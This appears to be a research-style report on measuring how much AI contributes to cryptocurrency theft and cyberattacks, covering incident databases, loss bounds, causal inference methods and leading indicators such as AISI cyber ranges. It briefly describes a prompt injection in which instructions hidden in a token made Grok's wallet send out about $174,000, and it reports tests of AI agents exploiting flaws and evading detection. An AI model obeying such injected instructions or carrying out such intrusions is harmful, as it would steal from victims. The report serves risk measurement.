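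News-based databases can be more careful than this. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) first keeps articles whose main words match a list of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then checks whether each article describes a specific event, with an identifiable actor, type of incident and AI system, and a time or place. General commentary goes into a separate group, so an article that merely warned about a year of AI-driven theft would probably not count as an incident. Software merges reports of the same event into one incident.

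A database built from news articles cannot correct errors or omissions in those articles. An event may qualify because a journalist speculated that the thief used AI, and the keyword filter drops any story that doesn't mention AI, even if the thief used it. The count could therefore rise because journalists have become more interested in AI. Zhang and colleagues list uncertain facts, uneven coverage and unclear boundaries between incidents as persistent problems for such databases.

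### The Binance theft

A yes-or-no label for AI involvement doesn't fit the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the exchange's account. In June an employee downloaded a tampered software tool. In September an engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, met the supposed company's chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attacker used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. The theft followed on 29 October.

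Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the theft on employees' "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain-language instructions. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, instead argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI rather than the attacker's, and that none of the other steps required an AI model.

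| Question | Answer on the public record |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker bring its own AI? | No evidence so far |
| Did the attacker use the victim's AI? | Yes, to help reach two developers' systems |
| Did AI play a part in the fake interview? | Unknown |
| Would the theft have failed without AI? | Unknown |

Answering "yes" would count about 95% of CertiK's gross losses for October as involving AI, while answering "no" would leave out a step that may have been essential. Neither answer would help much in testing a forecast that better models will help thieves find flaws in code. The uplift depends on whether the attacker could have reached those two systems some other way, and Binance is better placed to know that than anyone outside the company.

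Criminals can also benefit from AI they never use. If a developer publishes AI-written code without checking it, the AI may have created the flaw that a thief later exploits by hand. Hacken thinks such code is probably common but says nobody can measure how common, because developers' tools rarely record which parts a model wrote.

A forecaster should therefore record whose AI it was, which step it helped with, what the evidence is, and which of the four grades fits. The forecaster should also specify beforehand whether hijacking a victim's AI counts, because both sides will argue over that after a $6.3 billion theft.

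### Setting bounds

Losses involving AI can be bounded even when their exact total is unknown. The lower bound is the total loss from cases where the attacker is confirmed to have used AI. The upper bound also includes losses from every case where AI use has not been ruled out.

The lower bound from Hacken's figures for the second quarter of 2026 is zero, though one small theft might raise it. In May, an attacker hid instructions in a digital token sent to a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot, Grok, and got it to send out about $174,000 in cryptocurrency. Here too, the AI belonged to the victim's side, and the attacker returned the money within minutes.

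The upper bound on losses involving AI depends on which attacks AI could have helped with. Attacks on keys, signers and infrastructure account for $674.9 million of the $764 million. The remaining losses, about $89 million, came almost entirely from flaws in contracts.

| Where AI might have helped | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as a share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in thefts outside keys and infrastructure | $0 | $89 million | 12% |
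| In those thefts and in deceiving Drift's team | $0 | $374 million | 49% |
| In any theft | $0 | $764 million | 100% |

The 12% is a ceiling on AI's share only if AI played no part in social engineering, which Hacken itself considers a well-established use of AI. If AI may have helped with Drift, the ceiling is at least 49%.

Even the $89 million is uncertain. It leaves out the $6.7 million theft from TrustedVolumes, which Hacken classifies under access control. The cause was a check missing from a contract, so the theft could equally count as a code flaw, which would raise the total to about $96 million. The $89 million also includes $15 million that the operator of a trading bot reported losing, but independent checks support only about $7.5 million of that. Counting only the supported amount would lower the total to about $82 million.

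Investigators could narrow the bounds by closely studying a random sample of thefts. Suppose they take 20 of the quarter's 44 contract thefts, confirm AI use in five, rule it out in seven and cannot tell for the other eight. AI played a part in between 25% and 65% of the sample. With so few cases, each end of that range could be off by about 15 percentage points for contract thefts as a whole, but the range would still be far more useful than zero to 100%. The sample has to be random because investigators choosing their own cases would probably pick those where they already suspect AI.

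Ruling out all use of AI will often be impossible, since almost any thief could have asked a chatbot for help. It is easier to rule out that AI made an attack possible, because the attacker's history can be used as evidence. Hacken attributes the Drift and Kelp DAO thefts, worth $577 million together, to North Korean groups, and notes that nearly all North Korean crypto thefts in recent years have come from deceiving people and compromising operations. If those groups could have carried out both thefts without AI, then AI made possible at most $187 million of the quarter's losses, or 24%. Total uplift could still be higher, because AI may have saved the same groups enough time to attempt a theft they would otherwise have skipped.

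## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Even if investigators knew which thieves had used AI, they would not know how much those thieves would have stolen without it. Forecasters therefore need a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what losses would have been without the AI capability in question. Last year's losses are a poor baseline, because token prices, criminal groups and defences all changed while AI was improving. Statisticians call a factor a confounder if it changes along with AI capability and also affects recorded losses.

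### What else moves the figures

| Other cause | How it distorts an estimate of AI misuse |
|---|---|
| Token prices and deposits in DeFi | A rise makes AI look more harmful, a fall less |
| A few state-backed groups | A busy year makes AI look more harmful, a quiet one less |
| Law enforcement | Arrests and seizures make AI look less harmful |
| Changes in cataloguing | New contributors to a record make AI look more harmful |
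| AI-written code | Extra flaws make criminals' use of AI look more harmful |
| Defenders' use of AI | Prevented thefts hide the help that AI gives attackers |

Asset prices affect even a simple count of thefts. Asia Times reports that Chainalysis found median losses grow with asset prices. A theft of 1,000 tokens at $8 each falls below a $10,000 threshold, but the same theft exceeds it if the price doubles.

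North Korean government hackers can also change total losses more than any AI model is likely to. They stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, 51% more than in 2024, in what Chainalysis judged to be far fewer attacks. A Chainalysis official told Fortune (2025) that they were also getting better at laundering the money. In the second quarter of 2026, two North Korean thefts made up 75.5% of the losses that Hacken recorded. Excluding these groups makes the loss series steadier, but it also excludes any losses that AI helped them cause.

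Even a single firm can change how it categorizes losses. In 2025, the news site Yellow reported Hacken's figure for access-control losses in the second quarter of that year as $14 million. A year later, Hacken put access-control and operational losses for the same quarter at $290.6 million, presumably because the new category is broader. The $674.9 million lost in the second quarter of 2026 is 2.3 times the newer figure but 48 times the older one.

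AI-written code can add to losses even if the thieves never use AI. Those losses should not count as evidence for a forecast about criminals using AI.

### Three explanations for flat losses

Losses measure the net effect of attack and defence:

AI's effect on losses = losses AI helps attackers cause − losses AI helps defenders prevent

Suppose thieves rob 100 firms a year. AI lets them attempt twice as many break-ins, while the firms' own AI halves the share that succeed. The thieves still rob 100 firms, the same number as if AI helped neither side.

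Tests of AI in both attack and defence give mixed results. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI agents 209 publicly known flaws to exploit and to repair. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 against 161, though that gap could be due to chance. In separate tests, after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 cases.

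AI can also do well in tests without being much use to thieves, who have little need for a new software flaw if they can buy a working password. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that most organisations still get robbed through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed systems and known flaws.

AI's effect is already hard to separate from other causes in fraud data. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026) reports that losses held steady in 2025 while scams were harder to detect. Better defences could explain the steady losses, as could AI being less useful to scammers than people feared. Javelin also told Biometric Update that scammers were increasingly stealing information instead of money, to use in later frauds. If so, some of the harm has only been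 delayed.

A forecast can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Suppose a company predicts that releasing its new model would cause $1 billion in thefts, so it gives the model only to defenders for six months, and losses stay flat. The flat losses neither contradict the forecast, which was about a general release, nor support it, because the restriction might have prevented $1 billion in thefts or none.

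Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. If no wave of thefts follows, forecasters who predicted one can say that the warning worked, even if they were simply wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing two forecasts in advance, one for a restricted release and one for an open release, and scoring the one whose condition comes true.

If thefts from smart contracts stay low, restricted access is a better explanation than early patching. Early patching can stop only thefts that would have used the repaired flaws, and by November open-source maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Smart contracts are even harder to patch, and their owners may be anonymous, with no address for bug reports, as Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*.

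Elze gives an older case in which defences did change the trend. Thieves repeatedly stole card data from the tills of retailers such as Target and Home Depot, until chip cards and better encryption made the stolen data much less useful. A forecast that extended the trend in those thefts would have identified a real danger but overestimated later losses.

Loss figures alone can't separate the three explanations. Other evidence could.

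| Evidence | AI is little use to thieves | AI is strong on both sides | The warning was heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attacks on decoy computers | Few, or mostly failures | Many, and capable | Few until strong models spread |
| Organisations without AI defences | Lose no more than similar ones | Lose more | Lose more once attackers get strong models |
| An equally strong model becomes free to download | Nothing much happens | Losses rise where defenders lag | Losses rise, mostly at targets that did not patch |

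The best evidence would come from companies that release models in stages anyway. If a company has more suitable applicants for early access than places, it can draw lots. Comparing later break-ins at the winners and losers would show how many were prevented by early access.

### Dividing by exposure

The simplest correction divides losses by the amount at risk:

loss rate = amount stolen ÷ amount thieves could have stolen

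The card industry routinely measures fraud losses against card volume. The Nilson Report puts losses at 6.4 cents per $100 of card purchases and cash withdrawals in 2024, down from 6.6 cents in 2023, and credits defenders' use of AI for the decline. Total losses still rose if card volume grew by more than about 3%.

For DeFi, the amount at risk is roughly the money people have deposited. MEXC (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, puts deposits at about $119 billion, up from under $40 billion at their low in 2023. Losses had usually risen with deposits, but this time losses from hacks stayed modest, which Chainalysis took as a possible sign of better security. Chainalysis's main example, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, was the lending service Venus, which detected suspicious activity 18 hours before an attack in September 2025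 and recovered its funds within hours. But early in 2026, after nine months of preparation, another attacker robbed Venus through a type of flaw known since 2022, according to Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026).

A few large thefts still strongly affect the loss rate when losses are divided by deposits. Hacken's quarterly figures for DeFi losses total $647 million for 2025, or about 54 cents per $100 of deposits, using MEXC's deposit figure. In the second quarter of 2026, thieves took $751 million, mostly from Kelp DAO and Drift. Deposits were then between $148 billion and $172 billion, so the loss was about 47 cents per $100 in three months.

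The main assumption is that, without AI, losses would grow in proportion to the value at risk. This may be wrong because higher token prices increase the value of what existing contracts hold without adding flaws. It is better to divide a count of thefts by the number of contracts that hold money.

AI can also change how much is exposed to attack. When Aráoz urged investors to leave DeFi because of AI, anyone who followed the advice left less to steal. Dividing losses by deposits would remove that effect from the estimate, even though AI caused it.

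### Comparing losses before and after a release

The next remedy compares losses on either side of a model's release:

effect = average after release − average before release

Comparing losses before and after a model's release isolates the model's effect only if nothing else changed. Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By CertiK's adjusted figures, losses were $141 million in March, $570 million in April and $66 million in May. The model would seem to have quadrupled losses if March is compared with April, but halved them if it is compared with May. About half of April's total came from the Drift theft, which happened six days before the release.

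An interrupted time series is a better version of the same idea. It estimates the trend before the release and asks whether the series then jumped or changed direction:

weekly count = starting level + trend × weeks since start + jump × (0 before release, 1 after) + change in trend × weeks since release

The method's main assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied it to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using data from two websites where people report abuse.

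| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | Internet addresses behind malicious activity | Cryptocurrency scams |
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Estimated jump per week | 1.12 million | 722 |
| 95% range | 625,000 to 1.61 million | 416 to 1,028 |
| Jump compared with the old trend | About 24% | About 76% |
| Change in trend per week | −16,670 (could be chance) | +10 |

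The jumps are weak evidence that AI caused more crime, even though they are large and the one in scam reports remained after Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin. Both sites depend on people sending in reports, so the counts also rise when the sites gain users. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in the month ChatGPT was released, leaving many customers desperate to recover money and easy to deceive.

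The timing also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jump. Criminals would have had to take it up almost at once, but Dread's bank-fraud community did not mention such tools until 18 months after its release. In an interrupted time series, the researcher chooses the date of the jump, so a somewhat later rise with another cause can look like an immediate effect. Luu and Samuel note that adding a comparison series helps to rule out other explanations, but they did not use one.

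No published study seems to have identified a causal effect of AI on cybercrime, fraud or the exploitation of software flaws. This may be partly because, as Bengio and colleagues found, systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled crime are still limited.

Researchers can check a before-and-after test by running it on a date when nothing relevant happened. CertiK recorded 124 incidents from July to September 2023 and 238 from October to December, so a test using 1 October 2023 would show incidents nearly doubling. AI agents could hardly steal from smart contracts by themselves even a year later, so a similar doubling after an AI model's release in 2026 would not be convincing evidence that the release caused it.

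### Why release dates make poor experiments

Major AI models are released too close together for researchers to separate their effects on crime. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 releases from five companies. Three of those releases, Google's Gemini 2.0 and two DeepSeek models, came in the 40 days from 11 December 2024 to 20 January 2025. Share prices can react within days, so a study of investors can use a short window around each release. But criminals may need months to adopt a model, and by then several more have come out.

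The release date is also rarely the day criminals get access. Outsiders may test a model privately beforehand, so some of its effect falls in the "before" period. A company may then widen access in stages. Criminals shut out of one model can turn to a rival with similar abilities. GPT-5.5, for example, matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Defensive spending may also jump on the release date, because Anthropic gave its partners free usage along with the model.

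Hacken considered whether new flagship models explained the number of thefts in the second quarter of 2026 and called the correlation speculation. An unplanned outage at a popular AI service might be a better test than a model release. If phishing emails became rarer or cruder for those few hours and then returned to normal, token prices or new laws would be unlikely to be the cause. The test would need hourly records and would miss criminals who run their own models.

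### Comparing code flaws with stolen keys

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that AI should affect with the change in one that it should affect less:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Any cause that affects both groups equally then cancels out.

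Thefts through code flaws can serve as the group affected by AI, and wallet compromises, which often involve stolen keys, as the comparison group. A possible dividing date is 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that could steal from recent smart contracts in simulation. Comparing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 covers periods before and after that date and avoids seasonal differences. The counts come from CertiK, and the code-flaw count for the first half of 2025 is as Batycka reported it.

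| Number of thefts | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through code flaws | 114 | 204 | +90 (+79%) |
| Through compromised wallets | 34 | 33 | −1 (−3%) |

Subtracting gives 90 − (−1) = 91 extra thefts. However, this assumes that both groups would have gained or lost the same number of thefts, which is odd when one group is more than three times the size of the other. It is more reasonable to assume the same percentage change:

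relative effect = (204 ÷ 114) ÷ (33 ÷ 34) = 1.84

On this assumption, code-flaw thefts would have fallen by 3%, to 111, without AI. The actual number was 93 thefts, or 84%, higher. If thefts happen independently, the 95% range for the relative effect is about 1.1 to 3.1. The range is wide mainly because there were few wallet compromises.

An AI effect would produce this result, but so would any other cause that affects only code flaws. For example, trackers may have become better at spotting small thefts from contracts, or developers may have published more faulty AI-written code.

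Earlier years give a rough test of parallel trends. Beyer separates attacks on people, keys, suppliers and governance from other thefts. The same calculation with these yearly counts gives 0.56 for 2022 to 2023, 0.92 for 2023 to 2024 and 1.28 for 2024 to 2025. If the two groups had moved together, all three would be close to 1. A fall to 0.56 is proportionally almost as large as a rise to 1.84, and it happened when AI agents could do very little. The counts are small, so chance may explain much of this variation, but it could also explain much of the 1.84.

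Dollar losses are unsuitable for isolating AI's effect because a single large theft can reverse the estimate. Losses from code flaws fell from $283 million to $152 million in the first half of 2026, while losses from compromised wallets fell from $1.71 billion to $445 million. Difference-in-differences applied to these figures gives an estimate that AI added $1.13 billion to code-flaw losses, more than seven times the total stolen that way in the first half of 2026. If the Bybit theft is excluded, the estimate is that AI reduced code-flaw losses by about $320 million.

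### When AI also helps steal keys

The comparison group is useful only if AI affects it much less than the other group. Thieves often get keys by deceiving people, and AI can help with that. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which tested AI-written emails on human subjects, estimates that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. In January 2026, thieves posing as investors invited executives of Step Finance, a cryptocurrency project, to a video call and persuaded them to install a fake fix for sound problems. The thieves then used stolen keys to take about $40 million. There is no evidence that they used AI, but they could have used it for the messages, the false identities or the call itself.

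Suppose AI-assisted phishing accounted for 8 of the 33 wallet compromises. There would have been only 25 without AI, a fall of 26% from the year before. If code-flaw thefts would also have fallen by 26%, there would have been 84 of them, and AI added 120 thefts instead of 93. More generally:

measured effect = AI's effect on code-flaw thefts ÷ AI's effect on wallet compromises

If AI doubled both kinds of theft, the measured effect would be 1, and AI would appear to have done nothing.

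The method can also exaggerate AI's effect on crime as a whole. If AI makes code flaws easier to exploit, some thieves may switch from stealing private keys to robbing smart contracts, which raises losses in the affected group and lowers them in the comparison group.

Phishing would be a worse comparison group. CertiK's phishing count fell from 132 to 63, so using it would raise the relative effect from 1.84 to 3.7. CertiK attributes the fall to attackers choosing fewer, richer victims. AI might have helped them do that, in which case AI affected the group meant to be unaffected by it.

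### A series AI should not move

A check series records something that shares the same confounders but that AI should barely affect:

change in check series = count after ÷ count before, which should be close to 1

If the check series changes a lot, something other than AI is probably affecting the figures. The main assumption is that AI does not affect the check series.

Physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners are a good candidate for a comparison group because they also become more tempting when prices rise but don't require any code. A separate tally on CertiK's dashboard, evidently of such attacks, rose by a third, from 39 in the first half of 2025 to 52 in the first half of 2026. With these attacks as the comparison group, the relative effect on code-flaw thefts drops from 1.84 to 1.34, and its 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.2 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

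This doesn't settle the matter, because the physical attacks had causes of their own. They rose from 14 to 39 in Europe and fell from 25 to 13 everywhere else. A wave of robberies in Europe is weak evidence of how many contracts thieves would have robbed without AI. Still, the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group, so a forecaster should choose that group before seeing the results.

### Larger effects where AI helps more

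If AI is driving thefts, they should grow fastest where AI gives attackers the most help. A forecaster can sort targets into groups and estimate:

growth in thefts = background growth + *b* × AI's advantage in that group

A value of *b* clearly above zero would be evidence that AI is increasing thefts. The main assumption is that nothing else makes thefts grow faster in the groups where AI helps thieves most.

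*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* suggests one way to form the groups. It tested three AI agents on 387 contracts with real flaws. The agents correctly identified the flaw 23.5% of the time when the contracts were set up normally, but 6.6% of the time when each contract was spread across several blockchain addresses and the agents had to work out which pieces belonged together. If AI is contributing to thefts, they should therefore grow faster among simple contracts than among contracts spread across several addresses. People have always found the second kind harder to attack too, so the evidence would be in the growth of thefts rather than in their number.

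For ordinary software, the groups could be types of flaw. In Heldt and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. If AI is causing the rise in exploited flaws, attacks using this type of flaw should grow faster than attacks using types that AI repairs well.

For fraud, the groups could be defined by language. A scammer who writes fluent English gains little from a chatbot when targeting Americans, but could gain much more when targeting speakers of Finnish or Japanese. If AI is increasing fraud, losses should therefore grow faster in countries where few foreign criminals could previously write the language convincingly. But banks and police in those countries may also have had less practice stopping foreign scams, so fraud could grow faster there even if criminals arrived for reasons unrelated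 to AI.

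## Comparing loss data with earlier warning signs

A firm deciding this month whether to replace its old software cannot wait a year for theft counts and a suitable comparison group. Test scores, criminals' purchases and failed break-ins change sooner than losses do. Measures closer to harm are generally better evidence of it but give less warning.

The lead times below are rough judgements, based on the delays that researchers have measured so far.

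| Indicator | Lead time before recorded losses | Cost | What it validly measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Six months to over two years | Up to about $15 a task | Skill at a set task | Scores reach the maximum, and nobody fights back |
| Simulated networks | Six months to over two years | $1 to $430 a run, plus months of building | Carrying an attack through many steps | The networks are small and mostly undefended |
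| Studies of human uplift | Six months to two years | Weeks of volunteers' time | What AI adds to a person's own ability | Volunteers are not criminals, and models date quickly |
| Expert forecasts | Whatever the experts choose | Days of experts' time | Informed opinion where data are missing | Vague wording and shared assumptions |
| Criminal markets | Months | Researchers' reading time | What criminals want and will pay for | Boasts, bad products and private channels |
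| Observed attempts | Weeks to months | Decoy computers and log analysis | Use of AI by real attackers | Clumsy attackers are the easiest to notice |
| Exploited flaws | Days to months | Constant monitoring | Real attacks on real victims | Many attacks need no catalogued flaw |
| Losses | None | Little to read, a lot to suffer | Harm | Late, noisy and affected by many other causes |

### Measuring hacking skill in hours

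AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. To measure task length, AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It let each model use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fitted a growth curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

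The estimated doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7, which raises the implied growth from just under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model puts the later figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result does not depend on one release. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

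Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, but the test cannot measure how much better. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The token limit also makes models look weaker than they are. AISI keeps the limit because models succeed so often without it that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Criminals with enough money do not face this limit.

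### Simulated networks

A real break-in requires many steps in the right order, so AISI also builds whole networks for models to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which anyone can do by paying for them, improved results by up to 59%. The best single run reached step 22. On a seven-step attack on industrial equipment, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

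Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on the company network and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

The human times used for comparison are also uncertain. The seven-model study estimates that an expert would need 14 hours for the company network, while AISI's later evaluation gives 20 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference corresponds to almost two and a half months of AI progress.

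AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on the computers. The models had no login details and had to obtain the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

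The network took five months to design, build and secure, and both models solved it the first time AISI used it. This result contradicted AISI's own forecast. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index of cyber ability. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

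Averaging fifteen tests reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them. However, most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and only one focuses on defence. The index also includes AISI's tests and SCONE-bench, so it can't independently confirm their results.

New tests helped Epoch AI see the gap between the two models, because both scored close to the maximum on many older tests. In June, Epoch AI described one of the new tests, ExploitBench, as not yet saturated, but SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says the company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but AISI has had a similar experience.

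### What a perfect score leaves out

Tests on real products are harder to saturate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges and 17% of the "Hard" ones, so the testers' difficulty labels evidently did not match how hard the challenges were for the model.

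Irregular also tested how well models avoid detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues said evaluators neglect. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though the newer model was much better at nearly everything else. The difficulty of avoiding detection may therefore still limit losses.

Setting off alarms had no consequences for models on AISI's older networks, and Zero Energy had no security team to respond to alarms. Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services or real users. This could have made the task easier, but the lack of users could also have made it harder, because real employees make mistakes that attackers can use. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair as a statement about ability, but the result does not establish a minimum for harm.

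Testing a model's abilities does not show whether criminals want to use them. According to AISI, the Astra models found ways to break in that nobody had planted, but thieves often have easier options.

### People, markets and attempted attacks

In a human uplift study, researchers give an AI model to a random subset of participants and compare their results with those of the rest. This is the most direct laboratory test of how much AI helps an attacker. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure human uplift for the Astra models.

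Such studies need a lot of people. If 12 of 30 volunteers break in with AI and 6 of 30 without it, the success rate is twice as high with AI, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. A better model may be released before researchers have recruited enough people to be sure.

Criminal markets show what people will pay for, although many of the products are poor. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that sophisticated attackers rarely discuss their tools in public, and that other attackers may move to private channels. It recommends using decoy computers to attract AI agents and reveal what they are trying to do.

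The most important new warning sign of late 2026 was a rise in observed attack attempts. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software originally made for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

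AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. If attackers used models of about that strength, closed-model scores gave roughly seven to ten months' warning of the rise in attempts. But the NCSC has not said which models the attackers used, so this is only one possible reading of the dates.

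The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that attackers could already get the abilities the tools gave them. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough. They looked for things like forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, which usually have no CVE. A count of exploited CVEs could therefore stay flat while this kind of attack became common.

The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. If attackers build quieter ones, observed attempts could fall while successful attacks rise.

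### The case against waiting for losses

Losses are the best evidence of harm, but some precautions only work before the harm. Once a company has released an open model, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, so the company cannot recall the model if thefts surge a year later.

A record without disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI creates a 5% yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, and a 50% chance that it creates no risk. Even if the risk is real, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without an attack. After ten years without one, their belief that the risk is real should have fallen only from 50% to 37%.

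In practice, nobody has ten years of comparable loss data. Most of the data showing no unusual losses comes from a time when models were much weaker, so it provides little evidence about attacks that only the newest models could carry out.

A precaution should be judged by whether the losses it is expected to prevent exceed its cost. If delaying a release costs $300 million in useful work and removes a 1% chance of a $50 billion loss, it saves a net $200 million on average. These numbers are invented, but anyone making this comparison has to choose some, and past losses alone are not enough to estimate the 1%.

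Acting on early signs also has serious drawbacks. Hacking scores have repeatedly set records, so taking precautions at every record would make them permanent. Precautions also delay defenders. The case for acting early is strongest when the precaution imposes little burden or the release is irreversible, and weakest when a high test score is the only evidence.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

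Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

This example compares two claims. The first is that AI now helps attackers exploit software flaws enough to add $35 million a month to cryptocurrency thefts, and the second is that AI adds nothing. Someone who is undecided starts by giving each claim a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1.

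A year of total theft losses then shows no significant change. This result had a 94.5% chance of occurring if the claim is true, because the yearly comparison detects an effect of this size only 5.5% of the time. It had a 95% chance if the claim is false, because the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

new odds = 1 × (94.5 ÷ 95) = 0.995, or a probability of 49.9%

The year of data has barely changed the belief. If the claim were instead that AI adds $480 million a month, which the test would detect 80% of the time, the same flat result would reduce belief in it from 50% to 17%.

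VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. We assume a 60% chance that the count for the second half will exceed 250 if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, since better detection or the larger number of published flaws could also push it that high. Under these assumptions, a count above 250 would multiply the odds that the claim is true by six.

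| Evidence | Chance if AI is helping | Chance if it is not | Belief after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat total losses | 94.5% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Flat losses from code flaws alone | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| Shorter median time to exploitation | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 31-day count above 250 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 31-day count of 250 or less | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The chances in the row for flat losses come from the power calculations for thefts, and those in the other three rows are illustrative guesses. The median is weaker evidence than the 31-day count because the median can fall when more flaws are published, even if attackers are no faster.

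Two pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying the odds by both ratios. Flat total losses followed by a 31-day count above 250 still give a probability of about 86%, because the flat losses barely change the odds.

This assumes that AI that helps thieves rob smart contracts also speeds up attacks on ordinary software, and that the two measures don't share some other cause, such as a change in how security firms detect attacks. The result also depends on the guessed probabilities. If the chance of a high count without AI is 30% instead of 10%, the belief rises only to 67%.

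Another record score on a hacking test would also change this belief very little, because companies would keep setting records whether or not criminals were making money from their models. A poor score on a well-designed test would be more informative, because attackers cannot gain much from an ability that no model has.

### Scoring the warnings

The only way to learn how much a leading indicator is worth is to write down what it predicts and check later. This takes four steps:

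1. Record the indicator's value, the loss series it should affect, the predicted change and the assumed pass-through.
2. Wait for the agreed period, including time for late reports.
3. Compare the prediction with what happened.
4. Revise the pass-through before making the next prediction.

Suppose the number of contracts a model can rob in a test quadruples, a gain of 300%. A forecaster assumes 10% pass-through and predicts 30% more thefts the following year. Thefts actually rise by 12%. If thefts would have stayed level without AI, the measured pass-through is 12 ÷ 300, or 4%.

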